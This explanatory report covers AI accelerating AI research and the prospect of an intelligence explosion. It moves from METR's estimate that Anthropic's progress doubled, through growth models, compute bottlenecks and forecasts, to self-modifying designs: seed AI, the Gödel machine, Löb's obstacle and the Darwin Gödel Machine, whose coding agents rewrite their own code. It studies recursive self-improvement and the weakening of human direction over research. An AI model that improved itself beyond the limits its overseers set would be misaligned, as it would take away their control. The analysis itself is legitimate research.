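The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, reports that they improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

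*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The gap has at least two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

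Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. When the later, unreleased internal models are included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

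Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and how far its findings depended on the missing material. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published benchmark analysis supports an acceleration reasonably well, but the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders can't see.

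Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic acknowledged the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

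The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. Anthropic reaches it when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

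Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an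 uplift of about 12 times.

### How much of the speed-up is extra computing power?

Cotra's estimate is four times as large as the one Kwa made in July. The difference may be partly due to better models since then, and may also arise because she holds the computing power for experiments fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would not have kept it fixed. Once AI lets researchers write and test more ideas, each additional experiment becomes more worthwhile, so a sensible company would give its researchers more computing power. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out such an increase, because experiments and the final training run are separate uses of a company's chips.

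Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI multiplies research labour by K and the company multiplies research compute by the same amount, progress speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for the additional compute.

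The two estimates of researcher uplift would be much closer if research compute grew in step with labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast and research compute stays fixed, Greenblatt's formula requires labour to grow by a factor of 5.3. If compute grows in step with labour, both need to grow only by a factor of 2.5, which happens to be Kwa's figure. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the true requirement is probably higher.

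Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what would have been sensible for Anthropic. If chips were scarce, or if customers needed them, the company might have added much less research compute. If research compute grew only by the square root of K, AI's direct share would be 57% instead of 44%. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, measures the company's total spending on computing, which also covers training and serving customers, so it doesn't settle how much research compute grew.

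The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. The additional experiments became worth running because AI made them much easier to set up, and on that view METR could reasonably count their benefits as AI's contribution. But estimating how far automation can go requires separating the effect of AI's labour from the effect of running more experiments. AI research could speed up much faster than companies can obtain chips if added research labour produces most of the gains by itself, but not if each gain in labour needs a matching gain in computing power.

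### Judgement in open-ended research

More agents and more chips also make it more important to pick the right experiments. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. It says people still have an advantage in research taste, which means judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Code and training speed have obvious tests, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was good.

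Anthropic tried to measure a small part of this skill. It found 129 moments in its records when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

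The test favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human researchers had chosen badly, and the judge knew this. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of those. A model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% of an even mix. Such a model would be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but it would make research worse if it replaced the researcher's judgement throughout. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because every model was tested on the same moments.

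Agents do much better when they can measure success. In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, the agents had to invent methods, which takes some creativity, but they could test each one against a score that people had defined and then try another.

Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up enormously even if models never acquire good research taste. Ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up less than 10% of the work. If the share were 5% and agents did everything else instantly, research could go up to twenty times as fast, with the remaining human work setting the limit, as Amdahl's law describes. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit, because its agents now write code faster than people can review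 it.

The twentyfold figure assumes that setting directions, the remaining 5% of the work, would take no more time than before. But with twenty times as many results, someone has to read them, decide which to believe and choose what to try next, and this could soon become most of the job. OpenAI expects the same of whichever tasks are hardest to automate. People could save time by checking less carefully, but then they would use computing power on more bad experiments. How much this matters depends on the kind of research. An experiment that takes an hour on a few chips needs hardly any judgement, because an agent can try everything. A decision about a training run that will occupy a data centre for months needs a lot of judgement, and an AI has very few examples of such decisions to learn from.

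Forecasts of the pace of this change have recently been inaccurate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimates a speedup of about two times, but its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. Anthropic suspects that models will eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes, but concedes that today's training methods may never produce it.

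## Whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. That pace could level off, fall as the easy improvements run out, or keep rising because each better AI speeds up work on the next one. Only the last case would be an intelligence explosion. AI does speed up AI research, but nobody has shown that each speed-up leads to another.

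### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded, "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) identifies this passage as the origin of the term.

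The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI+" to mean a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+.
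3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++ unless something, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents it. He supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI with a method they can extend, for example by improving its algorithms. The third premise, the step that involves an intelligence explosion, rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could make this thesis false.

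Self-improvement could continue forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The proportionality thesis rules this out by assuming that the gains don't shrink. Even then, if every generation is 10% better and takes a year to build, the result is ordinary compound growth of 10% a year. The growth rate rises only if later generations take less time to build or bring larger percentage gains.

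### A growth model with one decisive number

Economists have a standard model of innovation that covers both the size of the gains and their timing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. When the computation needed halves, A doubles. Let R be research effort, which combines researchers and the computing power for their experiments. In its simplest form, the model is

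growth rate of A = R / A^(1/r)

Dividing by A^(1/r) represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The parameter r measures the returns to research. If research effort doubles every year, software eventually doubles r times a year.

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research and needs no extra experiments. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with A. The growth rate of A then becomes A^(1−1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the outcomes are:

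| r | First five doubling times, in months | Years to complete ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 1,023 |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | 3.3 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. When r is below 1, full automation still helps, but progress then slows. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink towards zero, and with r at 2 the equation gives infinitely good software after about 41 months. No real system would get that far, because r would fall as software approached its limits. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask only whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which growth keeps speeding up without anyone adding people or chips from outside.

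An acceleration can also be real but short-lived. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation that process needs, overall efficiency only doubles. Similarly, a program that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a model run faster, and less with new model designs.

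### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments also grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 1, the dividing line.

That figure is very sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, r is about 2.1. If it grows 2.5-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated for pretraining at the largest scale, r is about 0.83. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r unless software progress had sped up to match. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Estimates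 from other kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle the matter.

AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues account for this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, each point of progress must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, or the next point will take longer.

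The observed gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. If AI gave researchers no help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and made them four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff estimated, their productivity rose about 9% per point. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, in which case the true gain is even lower.

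But an average over more than a year can miss a recent change. An increase from a fourfold uplift to the twelvefold one Cotra cites would meet the 15% threshold if Anthropic's internal models were at most about seven points better than those behind the earlier estimate. That limit drops to about four points if researchers' labour counts for only 55% of research effort, as in Ryan Greenblatt's formula. Both uplift figures are self-reported, so this calculation mainly shows how quickly the loop could strengthen.

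Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper summarised an earlier version in July, in a note published by METR (2026). They called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

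### Ideas that get harder to find

Many sceptics cite the history of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more research effort than the last.

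The growth model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, at every value of r in the table. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which implies an r of about 5. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about one third for productivity across the US economy. Despite its high r, chip research did not explode, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers. If AI research were automated, better AI could add to the supply of researchers.

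The philosopher David Thorstad extended the case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that diminishing returns, bottlenecks and limited resources make sustained acceleration unlikely. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, have gained a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power.

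Whether such gains are small depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 extra points multiply the expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The Epoch index likewise rises by a constant amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor. Thorstad's point still matters, because nobody knows which scale suits research. A model with ten times the odds of winning a chess game may be only slightly better at finding new algorithms. METR's researchers singled out the same uncertain link.

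### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Estimates of r come from a period when companies were adding both researchers and chips. A software-only explosion would have to run on existing chips. AI could multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold, but they would all share the same computing power for experiments.

How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing power for experiments. When σ is high, researchers can get by with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them more carefully, but when it is low, they have to wait for results however clever they are. If labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises about 266-fold with σ at 2, about 32-fold with σ at 1, and just under twofold with σ at 0.5. In the last case,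 even infinitely many researchers could not more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must be above 1. With Greenblatt's share of 55%, r would have to exceed about 1.8, so the central estimate of 1 would not be enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could already cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

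They then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes.

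Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, at 2.58, which means one can easily replace the other. Their second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

The two calculations give different results because they measure research input differently. The first uses raw computing power, whose price fell. Companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their research costs, as one would expect if chips can substitute for researchers. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best model. The best models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their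 money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them.

Neither result is strong enough to rely on. The first calculation has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer so much. The second depends heavily on the assumption that research compute was one third of training compute for every company in every year, which Whitfill and Wu made because they had no yearly figures for research compute. A change in the true fraction could badly distort this estimate, though a constant fraction other than one third would do little harm.

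It is also unclear how often researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the final model. AI researchers might learn to predict from tiny models what will work in large ones, and the same chips would then support many more useful experiments. Better algorithms alone wouldn't have this effect, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the final model by the same factor. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, also help much more in large training runs than in small ones, and Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model in which better algorithms eventually bring no improvement until training runs grow.

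METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which counts against the compute objection, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if the stock stayed fixed.

### The slower loops through hardware

A company can run improved software on all its chips within days or weeks. AI can also improve chip designs, but engineers have to verify a new design, have it manufactured and install the chips in data centres, which usually takes more than a year. AI could also help companies build more chip factories and better machines to put in them, but a new factory takes several years.

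AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose and test changes to programs, has contributed to two of these loops. In 2025 it found software improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. Google could use the software improvements right away but had to wait for the next generation of chips to use the new circuit.

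The speed of self-improvement depends heavily on how long each round takes. A software loop that improves performance by 10% a month would more than triple it in a year, while a hardware loop that doubles performance every two years improves it by only about 40% a year. An explosion could therefore begin in software and then stall for lack of computing power until the hardware loops caught up.

The loops can also reinforce one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research in several sectors, where improvements in each sector help the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere made growth infinite within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.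 The simulation shows that an explosion could follow even if r for software alone is below 1, though over years instead of months.

Part of the economic loop already exists, because AI companies use revenue from better models to buy more chips. Outsiders can interrupt this loop more easily than the others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

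### Extrapolating from November 2026

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that if AI's acceleration of the company's research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She starts from her estimate that AI has multiplied the labour of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person. She expects the multiplier to keep growing as models improve.

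The extrapolation assumes that METR's estimate is right, that AI caused most of the speed-up, and that the multiplier will grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Cotra's own reasoning shows that the last condition is demanding. When research goes twice as fast, it also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising just to hold progress at double speed. If the multiplier stayed at ten, the acceleration would gradually fade.

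The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similar conclusion by several methods. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a date before the end of 2027, and extending Anthropic's self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gave superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only explosion is possible, which is disputed.

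The group's main model gave the earliest date, February 2027, when the forecasters kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the probability of such a speed-up below 4%, so the date rests on histories that had been rated very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong. Their result is good evidence that the old forecast was too slow, but it only weakly supports any particular month.

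### Friction between rounds

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is improving AI but does not expect an intelligence explosion. He argues that each round of improvement loses something to friction, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. In his view, more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

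He also doubts that companies can make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents built on the same model also tend to propose similar solutions. He expects that people will keep control of experiments that cost billions of dollars, and that company politics will slow the decisions.

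If other agents assigned the tasks, the number of agents a person can direct would no longer be a limit, but the agents would still be similar to each other. Estimates of r already include the losses from adding human researchers, who also duplicate work and compete for resources. Lambert's argument therefore lowers r only if adding AI researchers causes greater losses. Identical copies might well duplicate more work, though they could save time by sharing results instantly. Lambert wrote before METR found that the pace of progress had doubled. That finding is evidence against linear progress in the short run, but it can't show how long the acceleration will last.

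A workshop in July 2025 found that such disagreements are hard to settle with data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held it for experts from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants expected automation to compound until people had almost no part in the research. Others expected returns to run out, or the tasks that AI can't do to limit the pace. In an "expanding pie" scenario, research speeds up greatly but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

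Each side could explain away evidence for the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit to their general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress blamed poor software tools. When AI took over more research tasks, sceptics replied that those were the tasks easiest to define and check. The measured acceleration at Anthropic fits several of these views, because an intelligence explosion and a speed-up that fizzles out look alike at first.

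Even a true explosion in AI research might not produce superintelligence straight away. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's findings are evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that finds better algorithms might still lack the data to become an expert in medicine, manufacturing or politics. According to Toner and colleagues, the length of this delay would depend on how much data an AI needs to learn a new task and how far it can replace slow trial and error with simulation. Broad abilities could follow soon after if the AI learns quickly from little data, but if it needs years of experiments in each field, the explosion would stay largely confined to software and mathematics for a time.

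Informed forecasts now vary less than the theories do. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median probability given for growth in effective compute tripling by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November 2026 debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, although he doesn't expect full automation until around 2040.

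## Programs that rewrite their own code

A programmer could write a fairly simple program, known as a seed AI, that is good at improving programs, and set it to work on its own code. If each version is better at this than the last, the seed could in principle grow into a superintelligence without outside help. This proposal is older than the use of AI agents to speed up research at AI companies, where people still direct the agents. One seed AI design, the Gödel machine, has an exact mathematical definition but is far too slow to be practical. Researchers have built programs that improve by editing their own code, but only within limits that people set.

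### The seed AI

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea to the early years of computing. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. John von Neumann later argued that machines able to build other machines have a critical level of complexity, above which each machine can build others more complex than itself and below which the process degenerates.

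Many programs change their own code without becoming more capable. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves to avoid detection. Other programs tune their own settings and get better at a task, but they don't get better at tuning. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a program that also gets better at improving itself.

An optimising compiler, which translates source code into a fast program, shows why it is hard for a program to keep improving itself by rewriting its own code. Yampolskiy imagines running such a compiler on its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second another 3%, but the gains would stop after a few more passes because the faster compiler still applies the same optimisations.

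A seed AI therefore has to find new kinds of improvement, and it needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. It can either require a mathematical proof that a change will help, or make the change and test the result.

### How the Gödel machine works

The best-known design based on proof is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

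The initial program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

utility = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the present time step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the expected value under the machine's assumptions about its environment. The utility function also accounts for the resources that computation uses, so searching for proofs is worthwhile only if it gains more reward than is lost to the time it takes.

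The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may use without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, which events bring rewards, how the environment may behave, what the utility function is and what the initial program contains. A program can hold a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text. The searcher can't insert an invalid step because the instructions it uses to build proofs can add only axioms, valid consequences of earlier lines or direct readings of the machine's own memory.

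The searcher also writes candidate rewrites. For each one, it tries to prove that

utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the current program and searching on

If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite made this way is "globally optimal", in the sense that the machine can't take a small gain that rules out a larger one. This is because the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of all the rewrites that the current program might find later. Suppose a rewrite would double the problem solver's speed but delete the proof searcher. The machine can make this change only if it proves that the extra speed is worth more than all the future improvements it would give up.

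This guarantee is relative to the chosen utility function, the axioms and the initial search method. The rewritten program is not necessarily the best possible one, and the machine may never find a rewrite.

### Why the Gödel machine remains an ideal

Useful proofs are easy to find in a simple enough world. Schmidhuber describes one where the best strategy is to press a lever forever, but the machine's initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing the lever right away.

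Realistic improvements can rarely be proved beneficial in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an agent that writes software. The tool might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying language model, and no known axioms settle which. Proofs about the outside world also depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out.

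The machine must also ignore some improvements that would work, because it can't prove that they would. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt unproven improvements, because they can test them.

Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. The initial searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and gives shorter ones more of its time. A program of *n* instructions, each chosen from *K* possibilities, gets a share of K^−n. If there are 64 possible instructions and the shortest program that proves a useful rewrite is 20 instructions long, its share is about one part in 10^36. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second might need about 40 billion years to run each step of that program.

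Schmidhuber's analysis treats this enormous factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof. The search is therefore "optimal" by the usual standard for comparing algorithms but useless in practice, which makes the Gödel machine a formal ideal. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

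### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

A program that relies on proofs is also limited in what it can prove about its own reasoning. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms never lead to a contradiction, but Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb published a more general result. A system can prove "if statement S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can also prove S itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove in advance that every statement it might prove is true.

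The argument assumes that the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". It uses a self-referring sentence, L: "If L is provable, then S is true." If L is provable, the system can verify that fact and combine it with L to prove S, so by the assumption S is true. This is what L states, so the system has proved L and can then prove S.

Suppose a program controls a chemical plant and takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. Before handing over to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, the program has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can easily prove that the successor will take only provably safe actions, but it also has to prove that provably safe actions are in fact safe.

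Suppose that opening a certain valve is dangerous. If a program could prove "if opening the valve is provably safe, then it is safe", Löb's theorem would let it prove that opening the valve is safe, and it would open the valve. A program that trusted its own logic completely could prove anything in this way. A reliable program therefore can't have that trust, and without it, the program can't justify handing control to a successor whose logic is as strong as its own.

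A program that writes a smarter successor has to reason about the successor's actions in general terms. Checking each action individually would avoid the problem, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) explains that a program able to predict all of the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains that a program can prove its successor's logic is consistent if that logic is weaker than its own. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, so this approach is a poor route to superintelligence.

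Logicians have found several ways around the obstacle, all with drawbacks. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and reasoning power never falls below a fixed level. In one version, however, the agents' logic can imply that standard set theory contradicts itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a separate notion of when a statement is "assertible", which lets a system affirm its own reasoning without claiming that everything provable is true. It also mentions the cruder solution of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the usual rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief so that Löb's argument no longer works.

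These results matter most for a machine that requires certainty. MIRI itself thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. A program that accepts good evidence instead of proof can adopt a successor without solving the problem, as long as it can tolerate some risk of error.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, replaced proof with testing. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small amount of Python code that directs the model. The initial agent can run commands and edit files, but each edit must overwrite the whole file. The agent can rewrite its Python code, while the language model stays fixed.

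The system keeps an archive of working agents. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive and gives another language model, OpenAI's o1, a record of a task that the parent failed. That model suggests one general improvement, and the parent implements it in a copy of its own code. The system tests this edited copy, the child, on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Children that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

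The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.119, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Giving less weight to agents with more children keeps the search from concentrating on those that scored well early. The best agent in the main experiment descended from two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

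After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace specific passages in a file, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best attempt.

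The researchers also tested versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of 50 tasks, on which the initial agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

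The version in which the initial agent makes every edit is the most informative about recursion, because the agents it produces improve while the agent editing them stays the same. It still achieved about three-fifths of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so most of the progress came from repeated editing and testing, and recursion added 10 or 11 percentage points. The comparison isn't quite equal, because a two-week run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for this version. But 51.3% of the full system's child agents could still edit code, against 32.5% in this version, which suggests that the full system's agents did become better at modifying themselves.

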